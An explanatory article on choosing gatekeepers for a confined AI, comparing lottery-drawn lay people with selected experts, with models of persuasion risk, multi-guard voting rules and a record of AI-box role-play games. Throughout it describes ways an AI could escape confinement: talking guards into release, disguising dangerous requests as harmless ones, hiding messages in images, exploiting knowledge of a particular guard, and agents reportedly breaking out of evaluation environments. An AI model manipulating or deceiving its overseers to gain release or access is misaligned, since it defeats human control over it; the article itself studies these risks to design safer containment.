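# Who should guard a confined AI: randomly chosen people or selected experts

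## Gatekeepers and the question of who they should be

A confined AI is an AI system cut off from the outside world except through channels that people control. Writers on AI safety also call this a boxed or contained AI, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats boxing, containment and confinement as synonyms. A gatekeeper is a person who can release the system, widen its access or pass on its output. The strength of the confinement is a matter for computer security, but the choice of gatekeeper is a question about people. Put most simply, the question is whether a laboratory would do better with a selected expert or a randomly chosen person.

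Developers confine an AI because they have to test it before they can trust it, and testing a capable enough system may itself be dangerous. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) imagine an AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) trained to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A clever enough system could use the same bugs to gain access to the machine that hosts the game and continue seeking points from there, without ill will towards anyone. A system that knows it is being tested also has a reason to pass, whether or not it has the property the testers are looking for. A container therefore has to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and keep the testers' observations trustworthy.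 Nobody in this group proposes confinement as a permanent arrangement. In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues describe it as a testing tool for use while developers work on AIs that would be safe without a box.

A confined AI with no communication channel would be safe but useless, because whoever runs it wants something from it, if only a test result. Once a person reads that result and acts on it, the system has affected the world. Software can restrict the channel, but it cannot decide what should pass through. In the 2016 paper, Babcock and colleagues say that the container supplies the mechanism, while the developers have to set the policy on whom the AI may communicate with and how. Automatic filters can apply such a policy to routine traffic, but somebody still has to write it, make exceptions and rule on doubtful cases.

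### What a gatekeeper can give away

Release is the most a gatekeeper can grant. It ends the confinement, for instance by letting the system copy itself to a machine on the open internet, and it may be impossible to undo. A gatekeeper can also widen the system's access while keeping it nominally confined, by connecting it to a new tool or a single website, or by letting it run longer with less supervision. Passing on the system's answers leaves the confinement unchanged, but other people will then use its work, such as a piece of code or the design of a drug.

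Granting an AI a small request can have the same effect as releasing it. Code that a gatekeeper passes on may do on someone else's computer what the AI could not do from inside its confinement. Pictures can carry hidden messages, as Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016, or attack flaws in the software that processes them. According to the 2017 guidelines, an action that frees an AI, such as plugging something in, can look harmless to a person who does not understand its technical meaning. The problem remains even with the mildest design, an "oracle", which is a confined AI that can only answer questions. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) warns that an oracle's users remain open to traps and to social engineering (getting past a security system by manipulating the people who run it), or may come to depend on it.

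The best-known evidence about gatekeepers comes from role-playing games that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began in 2002. One person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. Under his rules, the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases it outright. A gatekeeper who accepts a complex blueprint for a nanotechnology device, or who lets the AI fetch pages from the internet, has not lost, although Yudkowsky grants that a real AI could obviously use either to escape. The games are therefore evidence about the decision to release the AI, which is the rarest and most conspicuous decision a gatekeeper makes. A real gatekeeper would presumably spend far more time on permissions and outputs.

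Under the same rules, the gatekeeper has both the right and the physical ability to let the AI out. It is worth distinguishing such a gatekeeper from someone who has only the physical ability. Where security is lax, an AI might get out by persuading a night janitor with a phone, however carefully the gatekeeper was chosen. The remedy is to make sure that the janitor and the system cannot reach each other.

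### Wrongful release and wrongful refusal

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of mistake. A wrongful release happens when the gatekeeper allows something they should have refused, whether that is an output, access to a tool, or the AI's full release. A wrongful refusal happens when the gatekeeper blocks an output or access that was safe and useful.

Let *r* be the share of requests deserving refusal that the gatekeeper grants, and let *f* be the share of requests deserving approval that the gatekeeper refuses. A guard who always says no has *r* = 0 and *f* = 1, while one who always says yes has *r* = 1 and *f* = 0. A guard who ignores the merits and grants any request with a fixed probability *p* has *r* = *p* and *f* = 1 − *p*, so the two sum to 1. Making such a guard more stubborn lowers *r* but raises *f* by the same amount. To bring the sum below 1, a gatekeeper must be able to tell good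 requests from bad ones. The sum can also exceed 1, which is a particular danger when the AI can argue. If it pleads hardest for the most harmful requests, a pliable guard will grant those more readily than harmless ones.

A guard who always says no is a strong defence against wrongful release, provided the guard really keeps it up, but the laboratory then gets no use out of the system it built. Cutting the cable would achieve the same result more easily. People who hear of the problem for the first time often propose such a guard. The sceptic in a dialogue that Yudkowsky posted to a mailing list (*AI-Box Experiments*, 2002) insists that "I can always just say no". One reader, whom Yudkowsky quotes in a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible*, offered to type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages.

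A wrongful refusal does harm beyond the lost output. Limiting an AI to a small number of multiple-choice answers is a known way to keep it from talking its way out. Babcock and colleagues accept that this works, but say it would severely hamper the system's usefulness and make it much harder to develop and study. In their 2017 guidelines, they argue that a team racing others will not adopt precautions that make it fall behind. They add that researchers may break something critical to security to get around an obstructive safeguard, and that developers may switch off an alarm they think is repeatedly false. Too many wrongful refusals can therefore lead to the AI being released without any gatekeeper's approval.

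A wrongful release is still far worse than a wrongful refusal, because users can resubmit a refused request later with better evidence, whereas nobody may be able to recall a dangerous system once it is out. This is a good reason to accept many wrongful refusals to avoid one wrongful release. How many depends on what the AI is for, since delays can also harm people, as they would if a gatekeeper blocked a sound vaccine design during an epidemic.

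### How the human guard became part of the problem

Doubts about confinement predate the term "gatekeeper". In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) asked his audience to imagine being locked in their homes, able to communicate only through a limited data link with masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. The prisoner in this example never has to ask for release, because the masters free it by acting on its advice.

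Yudkowsky shifted the argument from the advice to the person receiving it. His dialogue of July 2002 opens with a proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware, with one communication channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The reply is that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and that securing the box is beside the point because "humans are not secure". In a follow-up message, Yudkowsky said he was addressing people who planned to build an AI and hold it until it convinced them of its friendliness. That plan tests safety by whether the gatekeeper is convinced, which a manipulative system would try to bring about.

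He backed the claim with the games, and Yudkowsky confirmed a few days later that he had talked his way out in both of the first two, though he calls such results strictly anecdotal. By default, Yudkowsky's rules have the gatekeeper play someone intimately familiar with the AI project, who decides alone and may not consult friends. He listed committees of gatekeepers as a variant others might try. The guard in the original argument was therefore a lone insider with some knowledge of the field, not a member of the public.

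Academic work followed about ten years later. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, set out to state the confinement problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure box. He hoped the protocol might delay the harm from a superhuman AI while people got some benefit from it. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

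Babcock and colleagues then treated the human guard as part of an engineering problem in two papers. In the 2016 paper, they conclude from the games that past some level of intelligence an untrusted AI should not hold two-way conversations with anybody, and that at a higher level still, people should handle even its log files with great care. In the 2017 paper, they count human factors among seven subproblems of containment, along with modelling the threat and setting tripwires (monitors that shut the system down when something looks wrong). Besides persuasion, they warn that high stakes cause stress, which leads to mistakes, that an employee might free the AI for ideological reasons, and that a laboratory with a working prototype would attract spies.

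Babcock and colleagues note in the guidelines that most research on human error in security deals with laypeople or with staff scattered through a large company, whereas only a very small number of people need to deal with a confined AI directly. A laboratory can therefore screen and train these people carefully, which makes the problem easier, but they could also face extremely clever trickery. The guidelines do not say what the screening should look for, and the answer is far from obvious.

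The question has since become practical. In 2026 laboratories test capable agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) in closed environments, and some of those environments have failed. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A flaw in the software is different from a guard who gives in, but someone at each laboratory still decides which tools and connections an agent gets, so laboratories are already choosing gatekeepers, by whatever criteria.

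### Four ways to fill the post

An organisation choosing between random people and experts has to decide who is eligible and how to pick from among them. A lottery settles only the second question, and it can follow any amount of screening or none. "Expert" is also ambiguous, since it can mean someone who knows a great deal about AI or someone who is hard to corrupt or persuade. These distinctions leave four options.

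| Option | Who is eligible | How the choice falls |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone from the public | All adults, with no test of knowledge or character | By lot |
| Lot from a vetted pool | People who have passed a screening | By lot |
| Chosen for knowledge | People who understand AI or security | Selectors take those who know most |
| Chosen for reliability | People with a record of trustworthiness, or who have shown resistance to influence | Selectors take the steadiest |

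Sortition means filling a position by lottery, and juries are a familiar example. A gatekeeper drawn by lottery from the general public, with no special knowledge of AI, can be called a lay gatekeeper, and someone chosen for that knowledge an expert gatekeeper. Either method can fill one post or several, so the choice between them is separate from how many people must agree before anything gets out.

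Knowledge and reliability protect against different failures. An AI researcher may understand exactly what a new network connection would allow and still let the system talk them into granting it. Someone who has guarded dangerous materials for twenty years without a lapse may resist any amount of pleading but approve a request without realizing what it would allow. In the notation above, knowledge should help a gatekeeper lower both *r* and *f*, while firmness alone lowers *r* but raises *f*. Whether either quality has these effects against a highly skilled persuader is an empirical question.

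Reliability includes both loyalty and resistance to persuasion. A loyalty check might catch an employee who would free an AI out of conviction, but it would tell the selectors little about whether an employee would give way after hours of argument. If gatekeepers are drawn by lot from a vetted pool, the kind of person chosen depends on the screening. Requiring a degree in machine learning will produce a random expert, while requiring only a background investigation will produce a random person with a clean record, who may know nothing about AI.

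## The arguments for each choice, and what selection can achieve

People who plan to confine an AI tend to assume that its builders, or people very like them, will guard it. Jeffrey Heninger (2023) argues that these are the wrong people in *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. In Tolkien's novel, a magic ring works on the will of whoever carries it, with temptations suited to that person, and someone has to keep it until it can be destroyed. Heninger treats the ring as a hostile AI that can act only through a person, so choosing its carrier is the same problem as choosing a gatekeeper. The Wise, who have studied such rings for centuries, do not trust themselves with it. Hobbits, a rural people with plain morals and little interest in the wider world, resist it far longer.

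His explanation is that hobbits want very little and take a duty seriously once they have accepted it. When the ring tempts Sam, one of the hobbits, with the power to turn a wasteland into a garden, Sam reflects that he needs only one small garden of his own, which he can have without the ring. Fiction cannot show that real people work this way, and in the novel even the hobbit who carries the ring to the fire gives in at the last moment. But the story does suggest the hypothesis that modest wants and a firm sense of duty protect a guard better than learning does.

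### Prison guards and clever prisoners

In the role-playing games, the person playing the AI seemed to Heninger to win about half the time, which he finds surprising for a conversation of a few hours. He doubts that Yudkowsky, who won some of those games as the AI, could talk a real prison guard into releasing him in the same time. Prison guards, he writes, "don't seem to voluntarily let people go very often", although some of their prisoners are cleverer than they are. He concludes that the gatekeepers in the games were not the best available. They were highly intelligent people who thought seriously about AI safety, and he suspects that these traits made them worse at the job.

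Readers suggested other possible explanations for the contrast between games and prisons in the replies to Heninger's post. One pointed out that most prisoners have very little to offer a guard or to threaten one with. A guard who simply lets a prisoner go will almost certainly be found out (the reader put the chance above 99%), and the freed prisoner will have trouble repaying the favour while spending a lifetime in hiding. If this is right, prison guards are firm because of their situation, and they might be much less firm with a prisoner who had far more to offer.

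Another reader answered that someone who frees an AI could face the same penalties, including arrest and public disgrace. The games leave out these penalties, and their rules let the person playing the AI invent background facts, including that the gatekeeper will not get into trouble. So the games may understate how firm a real gatekeeper would be, whatever sort of person has the job.

Both replies give more weight to the guard's incentives and less to the guard's character. A laboratory can copy the prison's penalties, but it can't ensure that a very capable AI has as little to offer as a prisoner. Penalties also deter only a guard who expects to be caught and who believes that release would be wrong. If the laboratory punishes wrongful releases but never wrongful refusals, a sensible guard will refuse nearly everything.

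Another difference, which the replies do not mention, is that a prison guard has no authority to decide who goes free. Courts and parole boards decide that, and they regularly free people after listening to arguments. Heninger comes close to this point when he says he is asking about a guard and not a jury, which would start from a presumption of innocence. A gatekeeper whose only job is to keep the AI in resembles a prison guard. One who has to pass on useful answers and reject harmful ones has a job closer to that of a parole board, and people who have learned never to listen would be unsuited to it. Even prison guards are less reliable when the request is smaller than release, since some who would never open the gate will carry in a phone.

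In the replies, readers also disagreed about whether "just say no" is a legitimate way to play. One said it was not, because the gatekeeper has to keep talking to the AI. Another quoted Yudkowsky's rules, which let the gatekeeper resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced, as long as the conversation continues. A third thought that a gatekeeper who typed "no" every time was not really talking to anyone. Outside a game, a laboratory with such a guard gets nothing from its AI, as already described.

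Heninger would prefer guards who are "sincerely convinced of a simple morality" and do not reflect much on their beliefs. He thinks it might be even better to use people trained or selected for not changing their beliefs in response to new arguments, such as prison guards or spies. A lottery among all adults would produce only a few people like that. His proposal is to select guards for reliability, judged by how firmly they hold their beliefs. This counts against choosing guards for their knowledge of AI, but it does not support choosing them at random.

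### When it is sensible to ignore a good argument

Part of Heninger's complaint about safety researchers is that he thinks them unusually willing to change their minds when they hear an argument. He defends the opposite habit by citing *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (2013). Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young and finding him obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, several of whom were nearly as convincing as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong, and he concluded that his feeling of being convinced was worthless in this field. He decided to accept what professors of archaeology believed, even when he met a clever argument against it that he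 could not answer.

The name he gives this habit is epistemic learned helplessness, which means declining to evaluate arguments that one knows one cannot evaluate well. He defends it in terms of probability, and the reasoning carries over directly to a gatekeeper. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim is true after hearing an argument are

odds after = odds before × (chance of so convincing an argument if the claim is true ÷ chance of one if it is false).

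The more persuasive an AI is in general, the less a guard learns from being persuaded by it. Suppose a guard thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that a confined AI is safe, and the AI then makes an excellent case for its own release. If a dangerous AI would have been just as able to make that case, the odds stay at 9 to 1. The case might even count against the AI. If dangerous systems argue for release 80% of the time and safe ones only 20%, the odds are multiplied by 20/80 and fall to 2.25 to 1. The guard's confidence that the AI is safe should then drop from 90% to about 69%. (These figures are invented.)

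Alexander thinks most people pick up the habit to protect themselves. He says a skilled talker could argue the average uneducated person into anything, so such people sensibly refuse any belief that sounds "weird". Very clever people may never have met an argument above their own level, and so never learned to distrust such arguments. His example is terrorists, who he says are disproportionately well-off and college-educated, many of them engineers. If he is right, people drawn at random should have a defence that many researchers lack. But the essay offers little evidence. Alexander mentions that "someone did a study" of terrorists without naming it, and he bases the claim about ordinary people on his general impression.

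Alexander also praises responsible doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews have confirmed them. These doctors are experts, yet they distrust plausible arguments in their own field because their profession has taught them to and has built institutions to test such arguments. Expert gatekeepers could presumably learn the same discipline, so the example does not settle the choice between lay and expert guards. Alexander relies on his own reasoning most of the time and suspends it mainly for notoriously deceptive arguments in subjects he knows little about.

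The habit has two drawbacks for a guard. First, it depends on noticing that a claim is strange. Most people would find a computer's plea for freedom strange, but they might well approve a routine request for another software package without thinking about it. Second, as Alexander concedes, only people who never developed the habit can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. Likewise, a guard who discounts all argument cannot learn that a rule is blocking something valuable unless evidence comes from elsewhere, such as a test that the AI did not design or a colleague who has never spoken to it.

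### The case for careful selection

The case for selection starts from the small number of gatekeepers a laboratory needs, a point made by Babcock and colleagues. The laboratory can therefore turn away nearly every applicant and spend months training the rest. Babcock and colleagues also think a responsible laboratory would have the resources for outside supervision in real time, tested with varied drills, among other precautions. The laboratory would also learn something about its guards from the drills, since a staged attempt can reveal who gives way before a real one does.

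The strongest reason to want a knowledgeable gatekeeper is that firmness does not protect against a dangerous request that looks harmless. Babcock and colleagues suggest identifying actions with risks that are not obvious, so that laboratories can warn the people near an AI about them. Such a list would help a lay gatekeeper with the dangers on it but not with new ones, which a clever AI would have every reason to look for.

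Selectors also have to recognise the quality they want. Babcock and colleagues quote a maxim from computer security that "anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break", and it applies to tests of character too. A laboratory can measure how well candidates resist its best human persuaders or its existing AI systems, but passing doesn't show how they would do against a system more persuasive than anything in the test. Even the ranking of candidates may change when the attempts are stronger, because the people who best resist crude flattery may not be the best at resisting a subtle argument.

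In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong doubts that selecting guards for altruism would help. He asks the reader to picture an advanced oracle as a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed, and writes that against this "genuine altruism is no defence". A very capable AI could plausibly claim to provide the money a selfish guard may want or the end to disease and poverty that an unselfish one wants. Armstrong also expects such a system to guess each individual's weak points.

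Heninger's account of Sam suggests why altruism could be a liability. Heninger credits the hobbit's resistance partly to scope insensitivity, a failure to care more about a good thing when it is larger. Someone who feels the difference between helping ten people and helping ten million has a reason to take an enormous offer seriously, and people who go into AI safety often do so because they feel it strongly. Scope insensitivity would protect a guard against grand promises, but it would also make wrongful refusals more harmful, because the guard would be no more troubled by blocking a vaccine than by blocking a crossword.

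Armstrong thinks a developer should do more than "pick the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find, and hope for the best". Once the AI is in its box, the developer can add other controls. One is to limit its output to three answers ("yes", "no" and "undetermined"), so that any manipulation takes much longer. Another is to reset it after each run, which prevents some long-term plans from forming. The developer can also check a random sample of the AI's answers, chosen only after it has given them. These controls make the AI's task harder, though they do not make the guard any stronger.

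### The case for a lottery

The theoretical case for a lottery is that nobody can prepare for a particular guard before the draw. In their guidelines, Babcock and colleagues say that personal information about researchers should be kept from a confined AI, and they suggest preventing it from accumulating such information between runs. This is difficult if the guard is a well-known researcher, because an AI trained on public text may already have read that person's papers, blog posts and forum arguments, including those in which they changed their mind. It has probably read much less about someone picked that morning from the electoral roll. A late draw also leaves a spy who wants to bribe or threaten the guard very little time to find out who it is.

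Armstrong's random checks work on the same principle. He insists on choosing which answers to check after the AI has given them, because an AI that can work out which answer someone will check may answer that question differently. Drawing the guards late would likewise stop an AI from tailoring its output to a particular reader. But this protection fades once the conversation begins, because the AI can learn about the guard from what the guard writes. A lottery therefore helps most when shifts are short and the AI keeps no memory between them.

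A lottery also avoids a conflict of interest. An AI researcher at the laboratory may have spent years on the system, own shares in the company and have to explain every delay to colleagues who want to ship a product. Even without a bribe, such a person might read an ambiguous test result generously. Someone drawn from the public has no career that depends on the system's success, and would share in the harm if the system escaped. But a career can also restrain people. A professional guard stands to lose an income and a reputation, while someone serving for a week may have only a fine or a prosecution to fear.

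None of these advantages makes the guard harder to persuade. Over time, a fair draw picks people of average resistance, and it regularly picks some who are well below average. The case for a lottery therefore depends on whether unpredictability and independence are worth more than the resistance a laboratory could gain by selecting guards. Both sides are quantities, so a simple model helps to compare them.

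### How much selection can change

The model that follows is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. Let *a* be the strength of an attempt to talk a guard into a wrongful release, and let *z* be the guard's resistance, measured in standard deviations from the average person. A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely people are spread, and about one person in six is more than one standard deviation below average. The chance that the guard yields is

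logistic(*a* − *z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* − *z*)).

An attempt of strength 0 succeeds half the time against an average guard. The chance of success rises towards 1 as attempts get stronger and falls towards 0 as guards get more resistant. One extra unit of strength exactly offsets one standard deviation of resistance.

Suppose a laboratory tests many candidates for resistance and hires from the top 1%. The people hired score, on average, about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. But if scores correlate 0.3 with true resistance, only three tenths of that advantage carries over, so they are on average about 0.8 standard deviations more resistant than the public. The table compares them with an average guard and with the top 1% on an imaginary test that measures resistance perfectly.

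| Strength of the attempt (*a*) | Average guard yields | Top 1%, test correlating 0.3 | Top 1%, perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 12% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% | 7% |
| 2 | 88% | 77% | 34% |
| 4 | 98% | 96% | 79% |

Selection halves the risk that a guard yields to a weak attempt (*a* = −2), from 12% to 6%, but reduces the risk from a strong one (*a* = 4) only from 98% to 96%. An increase of 0.8 in resistance always divides the odds of yielding by about 2.2, whatever the strength of the attempt. This is a large improvement when the odds start at 1 to 7, but odds of 55 to 1 fall only to about 25 to 1, so the AI is still very likely to get out.

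The figures describe a guard at the average of each group. The pattern is the same after averaging over the different people in each group, with about 16% for a random draw and 8% for the selected group at *a* = −2, and 97% and 94% at *a* = 4.

Testing more people would add little. Hiring only the top one in a thousand on the same test raises average resistance to about 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the top one in a hundred. Training might help more. If it added a standard deviation on top of selection, the risk would fall to about 2% against the weak attempt but would still be 90% against the strong one. Armstrong's other controls look more promising because they reduce *a*. If a narrower channel turned the strong attempt into the weak one, an average guard's chance of yielding would fall from 98% to 12%, a far larger change than any hiring policy in the table produces.

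The model can also represent Heninger's objection. If the traits that make someone an AI expert also make them easy to persuade, selecting for expertise would produce less resistant guards. With a correlation of −0.3 instead of 0.3, the top 1% by expertise would yield to the weak attempt 23% of the time, about twice as often as an average member of the public. An expert would then be a worse choice than a randomly chosen person, at least for attempts that depend on persuasion.

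Many attempts would not depend on persuasion, however, so the model needs a second part. Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI can either argue openly for a dangerous request or disguise it as something harmless. The lay guard yields to argument 12% of the time and the expert 23%, as above, but the lay guard approves 90% of disguised requests and the expert 10%. The lay guard is then the safer choice only if fewer than about 12% of attempts are disguised. An AI that knows which sort of guard it faces will choose the method that works better, succeeding 90% of the time against the lay guard, by disguise, and 23% of the time against the expert, by argument. Even if Heninger is entirely right about experts, excluding them from the post could therefore be a mistake.

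The model can also include the benefit of unpredictability. Suppose that knowing the guard in advance adds some amount to *a*. If it adds more than 0.8, an unknown person drawn at random is safer than a known person from the top 1%, because the adversary's preparation outweighs the gain from selection. If it adds 2, the weak attempt succeeds 31% of the time against the known, selected guard and 12% of the time against the unknown, random one. A laboratory could combine the two methods by selecting a pool and drawing a guard from it at the last moment, which would lower the success rate to 6%. But the top 1% of a thousand candidates is only ten people, and a determined adversary could study all ten.

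### How many guards must agree

The calculations so far have assumed a single guard. Suppose instead that three guards share the decision, and that each has a 20% chance of yielding to a given attempt and refuses 10% of the requests that deserve approval. Assume for now that they decide independently. If all three must agree to a release, the chance of a wrongful one is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If any one of them can authorise it alone, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, which is about sixty times as high.

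Requiring unanimity increases wrongful refusals. A sound request has to satisfy three people who each turn down one in ten, so it fails 27% of the time. A majority rule is a compromise, as the table shows. The figures in the third column don't assume independence and instead include a 10% chance that the AI has found an argument that works on everyone.

| Rule for release | Wrongful release, independent guards | With a 10% chance of a universal argument | Wrongful refusal |
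|---|---|---|---|
| One guard decides | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 11% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree | 10% | 19% | 2.8% |
| Any one of three suffices | 49% | 54% | 0.1% |

The universal argument raises the risk under unanimity from 0.8% to about 11%, and adding more guards can't bring it below 10%, since the argument works on all of them. Guards could also fail together for more ordinary reasons. They might have studied under the same teachers and share the same assumptions, or a guard who has been persuaded might try to persuade the others. The natural remedy for the first problem is to choose guards who differ from one another, and keeping them apart until each has decided would reduce the second.

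A lay gatekeeper may therefore be useful alongside an expert. In the example with disguised requests, requiring both to agree would reduce the AI's best chance to 9%, compared with 23% for the expert alone. Two experts would reduce it to about 5%, but only if they failed independently, which is less likely for two people with the same training than for an expert and a member of the public. Which pair is safer depends on how much their errors overlap.

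Joint decisions can also reduce the risk more than selection does. Against the weak attempt, choosing one guard from the top 1% reduces the risk from 12% to 6%, while requiring two average guards to agree reduces it to 1.4%, if they decide independently. Against the strong attempt, both methods leave the risk at about 96%. A laboratory facing moderately persuasive systems might therefore gain more from adding a second guard than from improving its selection test, though this would cause more wrongful refusals.

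The rule matters even more when guards take turns. If fifty guards serve one after another, each with sole authority while on duty and a 2% chance of yielding, the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the laboratory instead puts two guards on each shift and requires both to agree, as the two-person rule does at nuclear sites, the chance that both guards yield on at least one of the fifty shifts is about 2%. Both figures assume that guards yield independently.

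Whether rotation does any harm depends on what the 2% means. It might mean that one person in fifty would yield and the other forty-nine never would. Keeping a single guard for all fifty shifts would then leave the risk at 2%, whereas drawing a new guard for each shift would raise it to 64%, because each draw is another chance of picking someone who yields. Or it might mean that anybody has a 2% chance of yielding on a given shift. In that case, one guard serving fifty shifts would also have a 64% chance of yielding, and rotation would add nothing to the risk. A lottery with frequent draws therefore raises the risk only in the first case, and finding out which case is true requires evidence about how people behave.

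### What would decide the matter

How much people differ in resistance is an assumption of the model. If one standard deviation were worth three units of strength instead of one, the same imperfect test would cut the risk from 98% to 83% against the strong attempt, and from 12% to about 1% against the weak one. Selection would then be well worthwhile. If people hardly differ, choosing guards by lottery sacrifices almost no resistance, and the laboratory may as well choose them for their knowledge or independence.

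Large differences between people help selectors only if they can detect them. The correlation of 0.3 is a guess. The true figure might be zero for an intelligence test or a background check, or negative for expertise in AI if Heninger is right. Finding it would require measuring who actually gives way.

The remaining unknown is how strong the AI's attempts are, which determines how much the choice of guard matters. If present systems are at the weak end of the table, that choice could halve or double the risk. If future systems reach the strong end, all the candidates will fail at nearly the same rate, and laboratories will have to rely on limiting what the AI can say to the guard.

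## Role-playing games in which a person guards a pretend AI

Most of the direct evidence about which guards give in comes from the AI-box game, which Yudkowsky began in 2002. One player acts as the AI and talks with the other, the gatekeeper, in a private text chat for at least two hours. The gatekeeper wins by not releasing the AI before the agreed time ends.

Yudkowsky played two games with no agreement beyond secrecy and a two-hour minimum before he wrote down the rules. The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up but may step out of character to refuse. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

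### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played the first game in March 2002 against Nathan Russell and the second that July against David McFadzean, and both men let him out. He had promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 for keeping him in, so letting him out cost them very little. Both had said beforehand that they could not imagine anything he could say that would persuade them. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, Yudkowsky adds that his second opponent was better known in their community and took the bet knowing how the first game had ended.

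People then began to offer Yudkowsky far more. He mentions $5,000, which the guard would pay if he talked his way out. He checked that his opponents could afford to lose the money and played three more games. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he did not like the person he became when he started to lose.

He gives no names or dates for these three games. A web summary, *AI-Box Experiment*, places them in 2004 and 2005 but offers nothing to support the dates. *AI-box experiment*, an article on a wiki hostile to Yudkowsky, names Russell Wallace as one of the two guards who did not release the AI. It quotes him as saying he took the question of release seriously, but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". The article also claims that Yudkowsky beat his own followers and lost to outsiders. If true, this would matter a good deal to the choice of guards, but the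 article does not identify the other guard who refused or the earlier one who released the AI.

Yudkowsky won both games with small stakes and one of the three with large stakes. This is weak evidence that larger stakes make a guard harder to persuade. If the stakes made no difference, there would still be a 3 in 10 chance that his three wins included both small-stakes games. The guards also differed in attitude, since the later ones seemed to him merely curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them.

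### Later games and the published record

The fullest later record comes from a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. By September, he had reported two wins, one in each role, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. As gatekeeper, he refused to release a player called Fjoelsvider, and as the AI, he persuaded a gatekeeper called SoundLogic to release him. A third party read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that it followed the rules.

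Tuxedage received many offers to play, accepted the two highest bidders, and lost both games as the AI. Each guard paid $300 and would have paid $750 if the AI had won. Alexei, the first guard, had put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2%, while Tuxedage had put it at 90%. Their game lasted two and a half hours and about 13,000 words, and Alexei says he came close to losing a couple of times. The second guard, who stayed anonymous, had put the chance below 1%. He held out for five hours after studying what Tuxedage had published about his earlier games, and he thinks he might well have let the AI out without that preparation.

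Tuxedage later announced a win over another anonymous guard and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That count seems to include his win as a guard, which would leave two wins and three losses as the AI.

Accounts by guards who lost are rarer. Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch, a software engineer, at first dismissed the challenge, believing it was impossible to lose. The two typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake, before Datawitch released the AI.

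Guards have also won published games, some of which were reported by the losing opponent. A programmer who wanted to play the AI advertised for a gatekeeper in *AI Box Experiment Are People Still Interested*, accepted the first volunteer, a LessWrong user called DaemonicSigil, and dropped the usual money stake. The programmer's prepared plan failed at once, and the programmer eventually conceded.

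The table gathers these games. A dash stands where a detail is missing.

| Date | AI player | Stake | What is known of the guard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | $10 to the guard for holding | Nathan Russell, sure that words could not move him | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | $20 to the guard for holding | David McFadzean, well known in the community | Released |
| After July 2002 | Yudkowsky | Thousands of dollars from the guard for releasing | Unnamed, curious about the methods | Released |
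| After July 2002 (two games) | Yudkowsky | Thousands of dollars from the guard for releasing | One was reportedly Russell Wallace | Held both times |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | — | LessWrong user who wanted bragging rights | Held |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | — | Tuxedage, who had already played the AI | Held |
| By September 2013 | Tuxedage | — | SoundLogic, curious about what could move him | Released |
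| September 2013 | Tuxedage | $300 from the guard, or $750 for releasing | Alexei, an acquaintance of Tuxedage | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | $300 from the guard, or $750 for releasing | Anonymous, had studied the earlier games | Held |
| By December 2013 | Tuxedage | — | Anonymous | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | None | Datawitch, software engineer and Ra's housemate | Released |
| — | A programmer | None | DaemonicSigil, first to answer an advertisement | Held |

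The guard gave way in six of these thirteen games. That is close to the half that Heninger mentions in his argument about prison guards, but it isn't a reliable success rate, because a guard who refuses throughout two dull hours has little reason to write about it. One reader of Datawitch's account had won as gatekeeper without reporting it and suspected that others had done the same; another recalled winning easily against a friend in about 2015. If there were fifty more guard wins that players hadn't reported, counting them would lower the AI's share of wins from 46% to under 10%. Tuxedage wrote in 2013 that an AI win was the exception among the "many many" games people had played.

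When Yudkowsky invited others to play the game, he asked them to announce every match in advance so that readers would have some idea of the statistics. Few players seem to have done this. Datawitch told a few friends about the game beforehand but did not register it.

### Who volunteered to guard

The guards in these games were volunteers, mostly from LessWrong and the mailing lists that preceded it, and the AI players then filtered them. In 2002 Yudkowsky agreed to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman one would persuade them, while Tuxedage filtered by money. The remaining guards were confident people with an unusual interest in AI risk, so they represent neither lay people chosen by lottery nor trained experts selected for reliability.

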